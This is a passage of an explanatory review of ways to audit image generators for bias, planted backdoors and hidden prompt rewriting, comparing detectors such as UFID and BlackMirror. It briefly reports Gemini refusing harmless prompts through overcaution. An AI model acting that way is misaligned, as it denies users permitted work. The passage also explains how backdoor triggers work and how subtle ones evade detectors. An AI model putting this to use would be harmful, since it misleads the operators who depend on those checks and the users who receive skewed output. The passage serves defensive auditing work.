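*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that needs only prompts and pictures. It uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and makes new ones from them. A language model writes 15 short prompts, and the image generator makes 15 pictures from each. The software keeps the five prompts with the most biased pictures, has the language model write two variations on each, and adds five random prompts for the next round. Each round takes 225 images, so the 25 rounds used in one comparison take 5,625, which would cost about $34 at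 OpenAI's price for low-quality images.

To score a prompt, the language model writes 15 descriptions of what it could reasonably mean. CLIP then measures the similarity $S_{ij}$ between each description $i$ and each picture $j$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(Q\{\max_j S_{ij}\} + Q\{\max_i S_{ij}\}\right)}{\text{average of all } S_{ij}}$$

A lower score means more bias. The first term in the numerator is low when some descriptions have no matching picture, and the second is low when some pictures match none of the descriptions. $Q$ takes the fourth-lowest of the 15 values, which allows for a few poor matches.

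In FLUX.1 Schnell, the method found scientists who were always men and dogs that were always on grass. The researchers also showed people two sets of pictures, one from a prompt found by the search and one from a random prompt, and asked which set looked less biased. Each of the 40 questions got 30 answers, and the majority picked the search's set as less biased on only four. This is good evidence that the method finds repetitive pictures, which is what it was designed to do.

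It is less suitable for finding planted skews. With or without the doctor backdoor, about four-fifths of the doctors shown reading fall into one skin-colour group. The yellow wall backdoor made the walls more varied, because it raised the share of yellow walls from a small minority to about half. A score that rewards variety could therefore miss the doctor backdoor and give the wall backdoor a better result. The descriptions may also leave out the relevant attribute. The 15 published descriptions of "a photo of a doctor" mention settings, equipment and gender, but not skin colour. An auditor can tell the language model to vary race or any other attribute, but must first think of that attribute.

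Another approach starts with the pictures and works back to the prompts. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) looks for pictures that Midjourney tends to return when it can't interpret a prompt. For example, "pagpag", the Tagalog word for a dish made from scavenged leftovers, might produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. The researchers grouped more than 750,000 pictures by visual similarity, then looked for groups whose prompts had little in common. This could help find a crude backdoor that always returns the same picture, but it might miss one that adds a particular skin colour or wall to many different-looking pictures.

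An operator could adapt the idea by labelling the attributes in its logged pictures and checking which pairs of words in the prompts go with each attribute. If one prompt in 500,000 contained both "doctor" and "reading", a log of 10 million prompts would have about 20 of them. Even with one picture per prompt, flagging pairs with at least 14 dark-skinned people out of 20 would catch the backdoor 93% of the time. If every clean pair had an 18.2% rate, chance would produce fewer than one false lead per million pairs. But the rates vary from pair to pair, so the operator would also flag many ordinary associations. It still wouldn't have to generate 4 million test images, and the search would cover the words its customers use.

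## Automatic detectors that check prompts against images

A platform operator can check each request as it arrives, which researchers call input-level detection. Unlike a search before deployment, this doesn't require guessing which words an attacker chose, because a trigger does nothing until someone types it. Software examines the prompt and the resulting image, then delivers or withholds the image. An operator without access to the model's weights can get more evidence only by sending the generator altered versions of the prompt and examining the images it returns.

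### Flagging a poor match

The simplest detector computes the CLIP score between the prompt and the image and flags the image if the score is too low. Li and colleagues used this check as a baseline for their own detector, BlackMirror. The CLIP check suits attacks that replace the whole picture. For the fixed pictures produced by the VillanDiffusion attack, the average score was 0.198, compared with 0.292 for clean requests.

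The score hardly changes when only part of the image changes, because the rest still matches the prompt. BadT2I lowered the average score only from 0.321 to 0.305 when it swapped dogs for cats, and from 0.3206 to 0.3203 when it pasted a small picture of a tower into the image.

Across eight attacks, the baseline caught 71.9% of the triggered requests and flagged 42.5% of the clean ones. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct), averaged 65.6 out of 100. If half the requests contain a trigger, a detector that flags every request has a slightly higher F1 score, about 67.

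A better threshold would probably help in some cases. For VillanDiffusion, the baseline caught every triggered request but also flagged 64% of the clean ones, even though the two groups' scores were far apart. In a second round of tests with different targets, the baseline's average false positive rate was only 21.0%, but its recall also fell, to 65.5%. Applying CLIP to separate regions of the image raised F1 in the first round to 71.1, and asking a vision-language model gave 69.3.

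### UFID: images that are too alike

The detector in *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the image changes when the prompt changes, rather than whether the image fits the prompt.

It appends a random, unrelated phrase to the user's prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer". It repeats this with other phrases and generates an image from each version, using four by default. An image encoder, usually CLIP's, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the detector calculates the cosine similarity of every pair:

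$$D = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the encoded version of image $i$ and $n$ is the number of images. $D$ is proportional to the average similarity across all pairs of images (six pairs for four images). A high value means the images are suspiciously alike.

In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a blue and yellow butterfly, but the prompt also contains the trigger "mignneko", so the backdoored model returns the attacker's picture of a cat. Adding Iron Man or a dishwasher to the prompt should still produce much the same cat. Without the trigger, these additions should produce quite different scenes.

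Guan and colleagues justify this with a causal argument. In a clean request, the prompt determines the image, so changing the prompt changes the image. In a triggered request, the attack is a confounder, a common cause of the input and the output, because the attacker both inserted the trigger and chose the target image. This creates a second path from input to output, which remains intact when a few words are added to the prompt.

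A theorem supports the argument, but only for generators that start from noise and take no text prompt. It assumes that clean images already vary more than triggered ones by at least a certain margin, and proves that a gap remains after adding noise to the input. The theorem therefore doesn't show that triggered images are more alike, and later attacks cast doubt on that assumption.

The researchers tested UFID on copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that they had trained further on faces or Pokémon pictures. They report an average AUC of 0.89 on both sets. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered request gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.94 to 0.96 for VillanDiffusion and 0.81 to 0.82 for an attack that makes the model draw a particular cat toy.

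Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that UFID can't reliably detect BadT2I, because BadT2I's triggered images are as varied as clean ones. If a trigger turns motorbikes into bicycles, the bicycles can still appear in any setting. To address this, they add a CLIP score to the similarity score, which gave AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94 on BadT2I's three types of manipulation. This result is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that BadT2I barely affects CLIP scores. The two teams used different prompts, and Guan and colleagues used only 100 per type, so the combined score needs another test.

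Other teams have found plain UFID much weaker than its developers did. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (Zhai, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an average AUC of 0.69 over eight attacks. UFID detected one version of VillanDiffusion nearly perfectly but scored below 0.5 on two attacks that alter part of the image. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that UFID classified 53% to 72% of requests correctly on prompts from DiffusionDB, depending on the attack, when guessing would get 50%.

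UFID's threshold may explain some of this gap, though the later papers don't isolate its effect. Guan and colleagues set the threshold using images from 20 clean prompts. They calculated each image's average similarity to the other 19 and took the highest average. If every prompt asks for a face, the images are very alike and the threshold is high. If the prompts are about unrelated subjects, the threshold would be lower, and the similarity among images from several versions of one clean prompt could easily exceed it.

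UFID also did badly on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a newer architecture. Zhai and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt altered the model's images so much that UFID was no better than guessing, even for a Rickrolling attack that replaces the whole scene.

### BlackMirror: one change that persists

Li and colleagues presented BlackMirror at the CVPR 2026 conference. It looks for a specific mismatch between the prompt and the image, then checks whether the mismatch persists when the rest of the prompt changes.

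BlackMirror first uses a language model to list the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model then lists the objects in the image five times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least three lists, which removes some of the model's mistakes. The language model compares the prompt list with the image list, treating synonyms as matches. BlackMirror labels objects on both lists "safe" and treats the rest as suspicious, whether they were added to the image or omitted from it.

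Next, it randomly deletes some of the safe objects from the prompt and generates five new images. For each suspicious object, it asks the vision-language model whether each new image contains it, and converts the answer into a confidence $s_i(o)$ between 0 and 1. The stability score is the average over the $N$ new images:

$$s_{\text{added}}(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(o) \qquad s_{\text{omitted}}(o) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-s_i(o)\bigr)$$

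BlackMirror takes the highest score among all the suspicious objects and flags the request if it exceeds 0.999.

Suppose the prompt is "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window" with BadT2I's invisible trigger at the start, and the image shows a cat on a bed, a window and a lamp. The bed and window are safe, the cat and lamp are additions, and the dog is an omission. BlackMirror might then generate images from "a dog sleeps near the window", "a dog sleeps on a bed" and "a dog sleeps", all with the trigger still in place. With invented confidences, the calculation looks like this:

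| Suspicious object | Confidence that it appears in each of the five new images | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (added) | 0.9999, 0.9998, 0.9999, 0.9997, 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| Lamp (added) | 0.98, 0.03, 0.01, 0.90, 0.02 | 0.388 |
| Dog (omitted) | 0.0004, 0.0030, 0.0002, 0.0010, 0.0014 | 0.9988 |

The cat's score is above 0.999, so BlackMirror flags the request. The lamp came and went, so it was probably an ordinary detail.

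The threshold is very strict. If four images have a confidence of 1, the fifth must still exceed 0.995, so an object has to be clearly present, or clearly absent, in all five. Loosening it causes many more false alarms. On the dog-to-cat attack, a threshold of 0.5 caught every triggered request but also flagged half of the clean ones.

BlackMirror runs two other checks on the same images. One looks for regions that seem pasted in. The other tests the image for six styles: oil painting, watercolour, sketch, black-and-white, cyberpunk and pixel art. For an alarm on either check, BlackMirror requires only that the model favour "yes" over "no". It flags the request if any of the three checks raises an alarm.

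### How often BlackMirror errs

Li and colleagues tested the detectors on backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They report using 200 short prompts per case, half of which contained the trigger. Besides the attacks above, they included EvilEdit, which changes some of the model's weights directly, and PaaS, which misuses a technique for teaching a model a new object from a few pictures. The table gives recall first, then the false positive rate.

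| Attack | CLIP baseline | UFID | BlackMirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog becomes cat (BadT2I) | 56% / 44% | 76% / 52% | 91% / 14% |
| Cat becomes zebra (EvilEdit) | 88% / 50% | 67% / 38% | 86% / 10% |
| Dog becomes cat (PaaS) | 96% / 28% | 74% / 52% | 96% / 0% |
| Dog becomes cat (Rickrolling) | 96% / 36% | 100% / 60% | 100% / 4% |
| Fixed picture (VillanDiffusion) | 100% / 64% | 83% / 0% | 100% / 28% |
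| Pasted patch (BadT2I) | 44% / 50% | 84% / 60% | 96% / 16% |
| Black-and-white style (Rickrolling) | 64% / 32% | 65% / 68% | 100% / 20% |
| Black-and-white style (BadT2I) | 32% / 36% | 88% / 60% | 96% / 28% |
| Average | 71.9% / 42.5% | 79.6% / 48.8% | 95.4% / 15.1% |

BlackMirror's average F1 score was 89.5, compared with 72.3 for UFID. The paper's text reports a false positive rate below 5% for BlackMirror on object swaps, but its table lists rates of up to 14.3%. UFID did better only on the fixed picture, the case that best fits its assumption.

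The second stage prevents most false alarms. Without it, BlackMirror flagged 93.1% of clean requests, because nearly every image contains something the prompt didn't mention or lacks something it did mention. Generating five new images instead of one halved the false positive rate for VillanDiffusion, from 56% to 28%.

The percentages are less precise than they look. All eight sets of BlackMirror results are consistent with a total of 50 scored prompts per attack, not 200. For example, 18 triggered and 32 clean requests, with nine false alarms, would produce exactly the VillanDiffusion figures. If only 50 prompts were scored per attack, the average false positive rate comes from roughly 216 clean requests, and the true rate for prompts like these could be between about 10% and 20%.

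The researchers also counted a request as clean if its trigger failed to produce the intended change. This is reasonable for measuring whether a detector catches visible manipulations, but recall therefore excludes requests whose triggers failed.

On a second set of targets, BlackMirror had an F1 score of 88.5 and a false positive rate of 11.0%, so its earlier results weren't limited to the first set. But it caught only 52% of the cases in which a motorbike became a bike, probably because of how it handles synonyms. BlackMirror instructs its language model to treat two objects as the same if one is a typical example of the other or if they look alike in most images, and the model may have classed a motorbike and a bike as the same object.

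### Detectors that look inside the model

An operator that runs an open-weight model can also inspect the model's internals. T2IShield examines the model's cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the image. Some triggers make the maps for all the words look alike. GrainPS looks for mismatches between a word's meaning and its effect inside the model.

Zhai and colleagues' detector, NaviT2I, masks one word at a time and measures how much the model's activations change, relative to the change in the encoded prompt. Masking a trigger word tends to cause an unusually large change. NaviT2I needs only the first step of image generation, so it can reject a request before the model finishes the image.

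Li and colleagues ran these detectors for comparison with BlackMirror:

| Detector | Access needed | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlackMirror | Outputs | 89.5 | 95.4% | 15.1% |
| UFID | Outputs | 72.3 | 79.6% | 48.8% |
| NaviT2I | Internals | 87.1 | 84.8% | 9.3% |
| GrainPS (four attacks only) | Internals | 91.3 | 91.0% | 8.1% |
| T2IShield | Internals | 47.3 | 43.2% | 45.3% |

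BlackMirror performs about as well as GrainPS on the four attacks that GrainPS covers, averaging an F1 of 90.4 and a false positive rate of 10.6%. When a backdoor changes something conspicuous, detectors seem to lose surprisingly little accuracy by working without the model's weights.

BlackMirror is slow, however. It took about 25 seconds per prompt on two graphics cards in Li and colleagues' tests, where UFID took 24. In tests by NaviT2I's developers, UFID took 33 seconds per prompt and NaviT2I took 1.2. For an operator that buys its images, BlackMirror's five extra images would cost about $0.03 per request at OpenAI's low-quality price for GPT Image 2 and more than $1 at the high-quality price. Nearly all requests would need the extra images, because nearly all have some mismatch in the first image.

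The rankings also depend on who ran the test, and new methods tend to do best in their developers' own tests. Zhai and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.963 for NaviT2I and 0.78 for the better version of T2IShield. Li, Liu and colleagues found that T2IShield classified 73% to 86% of requests correctly, much better than it did in the comparison with BlackMirror. Their own detector, which learns how image generation normally proceeds and flags departures from it, classified 97% to 99% correctly on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 91% on version 3.5. Neither the Zhai comparison nor the Li and Liu comparison includes BlackMirror.

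BlackMirror appears to be the most recent detector that needs only outputs. UFID was still the only black-box method in Li, Liu and colleagues' September 2026 comparison, and most other new detectors need more access to the model. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* adjusts the model's cross-attention and observes how the model responds. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) checks the consistency of the noise predictions during generation, which an ordinary image service doesn't return. *TokenScanner* (2026) scans the full vocabulary for triggers in LoRA add-on files. Its test is larger than BlackMirror's, with 15 attack settings and 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts for each model.

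According to *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, even with access to a model's internals, existing input-level detectors become much less effective when the trigger is implicit, meaning that no particular word activates the backdoor.

### Backdoors that don't fit the assumptions

Li and colleagues assume that the operator knows which types of attack are possible, but not which one it faces. This matters a lot for the style check, which offers only six options. They tested it on three of these (black-and-white, pixel art and oil painting), but none of the six covers a gloomier mood. The patch check searches for regions that look pasted in, so a logo that blends into a backpack would probably pass unless the object check happened to list it.

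The word-pair backdoors that Naseh and colleagues planted are a harder problem. Li and colleagues cite that work but didn't test BlackMirror on its backdoors, so any estimate of how well it would detect them has to come from working through its steps.

For the prompt "a doctor is reading a chart", the image contains a doctor and a chart, with no objects added or missing. This is true whatever the doctor's skin colour, so BlackMirror has nothing to verify and delivers the image. UFID should miss this backdoor too, because images of doctors in varied scenes don't become nearly identical when more of the doctors have dark skin. Naseh and colleagues found that the CLIP scores hardly change.

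Einstein's top hat is easier to detect in principle, because a hat is an object. BlackMirror could list it as an addition, but it would then have to find a hat in all five new images. The backdoor produced a hat in 47.4% of images across its test prompts, so the chance of a hat in all five is about 2%, if the images are independent. For "Einstein writing a letter", where the rate was 74.3%, the chance is about 23%. To catch a hat that appears half the time, the operator would have to lower the threshold to around 0.5, but at that threshold half of the clean requests in the dog-to-cat test set off an alarm.

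BlackMirror might also delete the trigger from the prompt. Li and colleagues argue that safe objects are unrelated to any trigger, so deleting them leaves the backdoor active. This holds for the attacks they tested, even those with ordinary words as triggers. When "beautiful cat" produces a zebra, the cat is missing from the image, so BlackMirror counts it as an omission and leaves it in the prompt. But a backdoor that adds a hat to Einstein leaves him in the image. If BlackMirror lists him as a safe object and deletes him from the prompt, the hat will probably disappear from the new images and look like a harmless accident.

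*AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of backdoor more directly, with a framework meant to detect and reduce planted stereotypes. The paper gives examples from Stable Diffusion 2. An operator worried about skewed depictions of people would do better to start with this framework than with a detector built for swapped objects.

Detectors are also likely to make the opposite error and mistake an ordinary bias for a backdoor, because strong associations persist when the prompt changes. In the MineTheGap search, FLUX.1 Schnell always drew dogs on grass. If a prompt mentions a dog and a ball but not grass, BlackMirror would list the grass as an addition, delete the ball from the prompt, find grass again in every image and raise an alarm. Prompt revision could have the same effect if the language model adds a stethoscope to every prompt about a doctor.

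Long prompts could also cause more false alarms than the short captions used in the tests, such as "A dog rests". When a prompt asks for a dozen objects, the generator has many chances to leave one out, and if it keeps leaving out the same one, the omission will look stable. Newer generators follow long prompts better than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which should reduce the problem somewhat, but Li and colleagues didn't test any of these newer models.

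### What happens at a million prompts

Half of the prompts in Li and colleagues' tests were meant to contain a trigger. On a real service the share would be far smaller, so the false positive rate would matter much more.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger. A million prompts would then include about 100 with triggers, and BlackMirror, at its average rates, would catch about 95 of them. It would also flag 15.1% of the 999,900 clean prompts, or about 151,000. Only about one alarm in 1,600 would be correct. This estimate assumes that the published rates hold for real traffic, which is probably optimistic for subtle backdoors.

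The other detectors have the same problem. UFID would raise about 488,000 false alarms and catch 80 triggered requests, and NaviT2I would raise 93,000 and catch 85. BlackMirror would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be correct. Confirming a rate that low would take about 30,000 clean prompts without a false alarm, far more than any of these tests used.

An operator therefore can't block every flagged request, because that would wrongly reject about one in seven customer requests. Reviewing the alarms by hand isn't practical either. Running BlackMirror on a million prompts would also take about 295 days on the researchers' two graphics cards, though a large company could divide the work among many more.

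Six of the eight attacks in the main test used triggers that few people would type in an English prompt: an invisible space, an "ô" in place of an "o", or the placeholder "[V]". An operator could strip or replace these before the prompt reaches the model, which would take much less computation. Li and colleagues mention a similar existing defence, which edits characters and substitutes synonyms to weaken triggers. That defence wouldn't help much against "beautiful cat" if it left both words alone, and replacing ordinary words risks changing what the customer asked for.

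The alarms could still be useful if the operator groups them by the words in the prompts. If 20 prompts contain the same trigger word, BlackMirror would flag about 19 of them. At a 15% false positive rate, it would flag an average of three if the word were harmless. The chance of 15 or more alarms from a harmless word is about three in a billion, so a trigger would stand out even in a very large vocabulary. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, the operator would need about 200,000 prompts to collect 20 that contain it.

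None of the researchers tested this use of the alarms. The rates would vary from word to word, and strong ordinary associations would also rank near the top of the list, as in a search of logged pictures for suspicious word pairs. But staff would review a list of words instead of 151,000 separate alarms.

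## Tracing a skew to hidden prompt rewriting

Counting pictures or following up a detector's alarms can reveal a skew and the prompts that trigger it, but not which stage of the service caused it. The service might rewrite prompts to include the overrepresented feature, the image model might add it without being prompted to, or a filter might remove pictures that lack it. At least twice, users have inferred from odd pictures that a well-known service was secretly intervening, but most of what they learned about the intervention came from the company.

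### The words on DALL-E 2's signs

In July 2022, Richard Zhang of Adobe Research gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 the unfinished prompt "a person holding a sign that says". The picture showed a Black woman with a sign that read "BLACK". According to New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (2022), a similar prompt for pixel art produced a woman whose sign read "FEMALE", and one for a stick figure produced a man with the caption "BLACK MALE". Other people posted more examples that week.

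The trick works because the request stops where the sign's text should begin, so the image model treats any word the service adds to the end of the prompt as the text of the sign. Jamie Simon of the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that generated images rarely contained coherent text that wasn't in the prompt. The words also matched the people in the pictures, which would be an odd coincidence if the model had generated the words without being prompted. Neither retraining on more varied photographs nor selecting finished pictures for variety would put "FEMALE" on a sign. So a handful of pictures gave good evidence of a stage that added text, which thousands of ordinary portraits could not have done.

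The signs didn't show how often the service added words, which words it chose from or which prompts it altered. People tended to share the striking pictures, so nobody outside OpenAI knew how many signs were blank or gibberish. New Scientist wanted to run its own tests, but the company declined to give it access.

OpenAI had already announced a new technique in July 2022 to make pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. The technique worked "at the system level" when a prompt described a person, such as a firefighter, without giving a race or gender. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement didn't mention adding words to prompts. A spokesperson later told New Scientist that the system added a race and gender to underspecified prompts, "with weights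 based on the world's population".

A sign test would probably work less well today. A language model that rewrites the whole prompt could put "a Black woman" at the start of the sentence and invent a slogan for the sign, so an ordinary slogan is not evidence that the service left the prompt unchanged.

Providers can also change the rule without telling anyone. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts that Derek Leben extracted ChatGPT's image instructions in December 2023. They required the language model to specify people's gender and ancestry and to give different ancestries equal probability, which is quite different from weighting them by world population. The rule was gone from the instructions by the next month.

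### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, historically inaccurate pictures revealed a skew in Google's Gemini app. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over the app's apparent refusal to show white people. Morris (2024) reported on February 22, in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, that Google had paused the feature.

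In this case, users needed only a few images to suspect that a rule was being applied too widely, because ordinary training data is very unlikely to produce a Black soldier in a Nazi uniform. The same rule could have affected pictures of dog walkers for months without attracting attention. A dog walker can be almost anyone, so users would have had to count images and measure the bias rate to detect the change.

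The day after the pause, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He added that the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

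Someone looking at the pictures and refusals could reasonably have suspected a single rule against showing white people. Google blamed two faults and denied wanting to exclude any group. The outputs fit both accounts, so they can't show what anyone intended.

Raghavan's explanation is too vague to show which stage caused the error. He says that the feature was built on Google's Imagen 2 model, but "tuned" could mean that Google trained the model further, gave instructions to the language model that wrote its prompts, or adjusted a filter. His admission of error is still fairly credible, since it was embarrassing to make.

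### WORLDVIEW: reading the rewritten prompts

Urman and colleagues could examine one hidden stage directly because some services return the rewritten prompt to API customers. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short prompts such as "a couple" and "a family". Each appears once in English with no country, and again in 31 contexts that pair a country or territory with a language, such as Finland with Swedish. That makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

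The researchers sent these to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. For GPT-Image-1.5, they chose a small language model, gpt-5.4-nano, to rewrite the prompts.

Some of the rewrites add tourist clichés. DALL-E 3's version of "an opposition politician in Australia" put the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. It showed a person doing sports in Egypt running along the Nile with pyramids behind them. GPT-Image placed a lawyer in Finland in front of snow-dusted buildings.

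The first of the two main scores measures markedness, or how far naming a context moves the rewritten prompt away from the version with no country:

$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \cos\bigl(e(r_{p,c}),\, e(r_{p,0})\bigr)$$

Here $r_{p,c}$ is the rewritten version of prompt $p$ in context $c$, $r_{p,0}$ is the rewrite with no context, and $e$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A score of 0 means naming the country made no difference.

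The second score measures flattening, the reduction of a country to a few stock words. The researchers look for words that are common in one context's rewritten prompts but rare in the others', after removing country names, cities and famous landmarks. The published scores for text fit an average of two shares:

$$\text{flattening} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{prevalence} + \text{spread})$$

Prevalence is the share of the context's vocabulary that is distinctive, and spread is the share of its prompts that contain at least one of the ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the vocabulary is distinctive and 90% of the prompts contain at least one of those ten words, the score is 0.55.

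The United States was closest to the default in all three systems, with markedness of 0.21 to 0.31, and the United Kingdom came next at 0.24 to 0.35. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest markedness, up to 0.47, followed by contexts in the Middle East and North Africa.

The user asked for some of this difference, since a picture of a lawyer in Finland should probably differ from a picture of a lawyer in no particular country. Language may contribute too, because the baseline prompts were in English, like the American and British ones. But Germany, whose prompts were in German, was the third-closest context to the baseline, so language can't be the whole explanation. The length of the rewritten prompts explained less than 0.1% of the variation.

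Flattening is harder to defend as a response to the request. The Swiss and Nordic contexts scored highest for flattening, with 0.55 for Finland in Swedish and more than 0.48 for every Swiss version. Only 15% to 22% of their vocabulary was distinctive, but the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts. "Snow" and "pine" appeared in Finnish prompts about advertising, politics and family life. Chinese, Ukrainian and Romanian prompts had more distinctive words, but these appeared mostly where they were relevant to the subject.

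The ranking changed only moderately when the researchers tried other cut-offs for distinctive words. However, the word lists contain some word fragments. One of GPT-Image's top ten words for Finland is "henkil", apparently the Finnish word for "person" after the software removed its accented letter.

Reading the rewritten text shows which stage added a word, but not why. The same rewriting stage can introduce both deliberate steering and accidental bias. DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler, which looks like the result of a diversity instruction or a pattern the language model had learned from one. The koala is more likely an accidental association. Urman and colleagues suspect shared training data because similar stereotypes recur in all three systems.

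The API also exposed part of another stage, the filter. DALL-E 3's refusals were almost all in politics, with rates of 72% for mainland China, 66% for Taiwan and 50% for Russia, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking contexts. When it refused every attempt at a prompt, it did not return the rewritten prompt, so the researchers could not check whether its wording had set off the filter.

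### Giving both prompts to the same image model

A word in the rewritten prompt doesn't prove that rewriting caused the matching feature in the picture. An image model that associates Egypt with pyramids might draw them even if the prompt doesn't mention them. The researchers had a vision-language model describe the pictures. Depending on the system, 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the descriptions were also among the most distinctive words in the rewritten prompts. Rewriting could have caused anywhere from very little to all of that overlap.

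They tested this with two open-weight models that have no rewriting stage, Flux 2 Dev and SDXL Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each model generated images from the original prompt and from GPT-Image's rewritten version, for the American, British, Australian and Indian contexts. Each model's own biases were the same for both prompts, so a consistent difference between the two sets of images had to come from the text.

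The table shows how often a word appeared in the descriptions of the pictures.

| Context and word | Flux, original prompt | Flux, rewritten prompt | SDXL, original prompt | SDXL, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Australia, "arid" | 2.6% | 13.6% | 2.2% | 11.4% |
| UK, "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| UK, "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |

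At least 13 words became significantly more common in each model's pictures, and only one or two became rarer. For the flag, the effect of rewriting can be separated from the model's own tendency. Flux included the flag in 11.7% of the British pictures without any rewriting, so rewriting accounts for about 28 of the 40 percentage points.

India was a partial exception. Both image models drew features such as bindis and dhotis when given the original prompts, and rewriting mostly added other stereotypes, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. An auditor who saw only the finished pictures would have found stereotypes of both India and Britain, with no sign that the image model was responsible for much more of the stereotyping of India than of Britain.

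Markedness also rose in the pictures for every context and both models, though not significantly for India with SDXL. The pictures are weaker evidence than the words, because the researchers appear to measure distance from pictures made with unrewritten prompts. Any added detail, such as a desk or different lighting, could therefore raise the score. In Flux's pictures, the typical increase was largest for the United States (0.084), where flattening barely changed. Rewriting seems unlikely to have made those pictures more nationally stereotyped than the British ones.

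The experiment has other limits. All four contexts are English-speaking, and they don't include the countries with the most flattened text. All the rewrites came from one small language model, and a larger one inside ChatGPT might write something different. The experiment also tested GPT-Image's text on Flux and SDXL, not on GPT-Image itself, which might put flags in British pictures with or without the rewrite.

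An extra test on Switzerland covers part of the first gap. The image models drew each prompt in three versions: translated into German, French or Italian; in English with "in Switzerland" added; and as GPT-Image's rewrite of that English version. The rewrite introduced words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue" into the descriptions, compared with the English version it was based on. Words such as "billboard" and "stovetop" distinguished the translated prompts from the English ones. Rewriting therefore had an effect separate from that of the prompt's language in at least one heavily flattened context.

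Imagen 4 might have allowed a more direct test. Urman and colleagues write that users could not control its prompt rewriting, but Google's documentation describes a setting that turns it off. If that setting worked, a customer could have compared the same commercial image model with and without rewriting.

### Four services with the same pictures

An example with invented numbers helps show why images alone are not enough. Each of these four services shows women in exactly half of the doctor pictures it delivers.

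| Service | Rewritten prompt asks for a woman / a man / neither | Women among delivered pictures where it asks for neither | Requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: balanced image model | 0% / 0% / 100% | 50% | 0% |
| B: rewriter always chooses | 50% / 50% / 0% | No such pictures | 0% |
| C: rewriter partly corrects a skewed model | 40% / 10% / 50% | 20% | 0% |
| D: filter blocks a third of the pictures of women | 0% / 0% / 100% | 50% | 20% |

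In D, the image model draws women 60% of the time, and the filter lowers that to 50%. No number of pictures would distinguish these services, because a larger sample only measures the same 50% more precisely.

The rewritten prompts distinguish B and C from the other services. Of 200 pictures from service C, about 100 would come from prompts that left the doctor's sex open, and about 20 of those would show women. A balanced image model would produce so few women in less than one in a billion sets of 100 pictures. The blocked requests distinguish A from D. But if D quietly replaced every blocked picture, even someone with all the rewritten prompts couldn't tell D from A.

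Sorting pictures by what the prompt mentions can also mislead, because a rewrite can affect an attribute without naming it. In Plitsis and colleagues' tests, the phrase "with intense focus" produced more male scientists. A rewriter that often added that phrase would make the image model look more skewed than it was. Giving the original and rewritten prompts to the same model avoids this problem because it compares the effects of the whole prompts.

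That comparison requires a version of the image model that doesn't rewrite prompts. If the only available service rewrites everything, it will rewrite the auditor's already rewritten text again. Testing the text on another image model, as Urman and colleagues did, can show that the text is enough to cause a skew, but not how much of the original service's skew came from it.

Rewriting also makes backdoors harder to find. With the word-pair backdoor that Naseh and colleagues planted, a rewriter could remove both trigger words by changing "a doctor is reading a chart" to "a physician studies a chart". It could also add "reading" to a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. An auditor who recorded only the original prompts might link the skew to the wrong words or conclude that it appeared at random.

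The rewritten text would also have helped with some disputes about ordinary bias. Hammad and Sowah suspected that DALL-E 3 favoured women because of hidden changes to their prompts. DALL-E 3's API returned its rewritten prompts, so anyone could have checked this by running similar prompts through it and counting the rewrites that specified a woman. That is no longer possible, because OpenAI retired the model on May 12, 2026.

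### What providers show now

The other two systems in the WORLDVIEW audit are no longer available either. Google planned to shut down all its Imagen models as early as August 17, and OpenAI scheduled the end of GPT-Image-1.5 for December 1. Urman and colleagues have not released the pictures, but they have released the rewritten prompts and their code, so other researchers can still repeat the comparison on open models and extend it to more countries.

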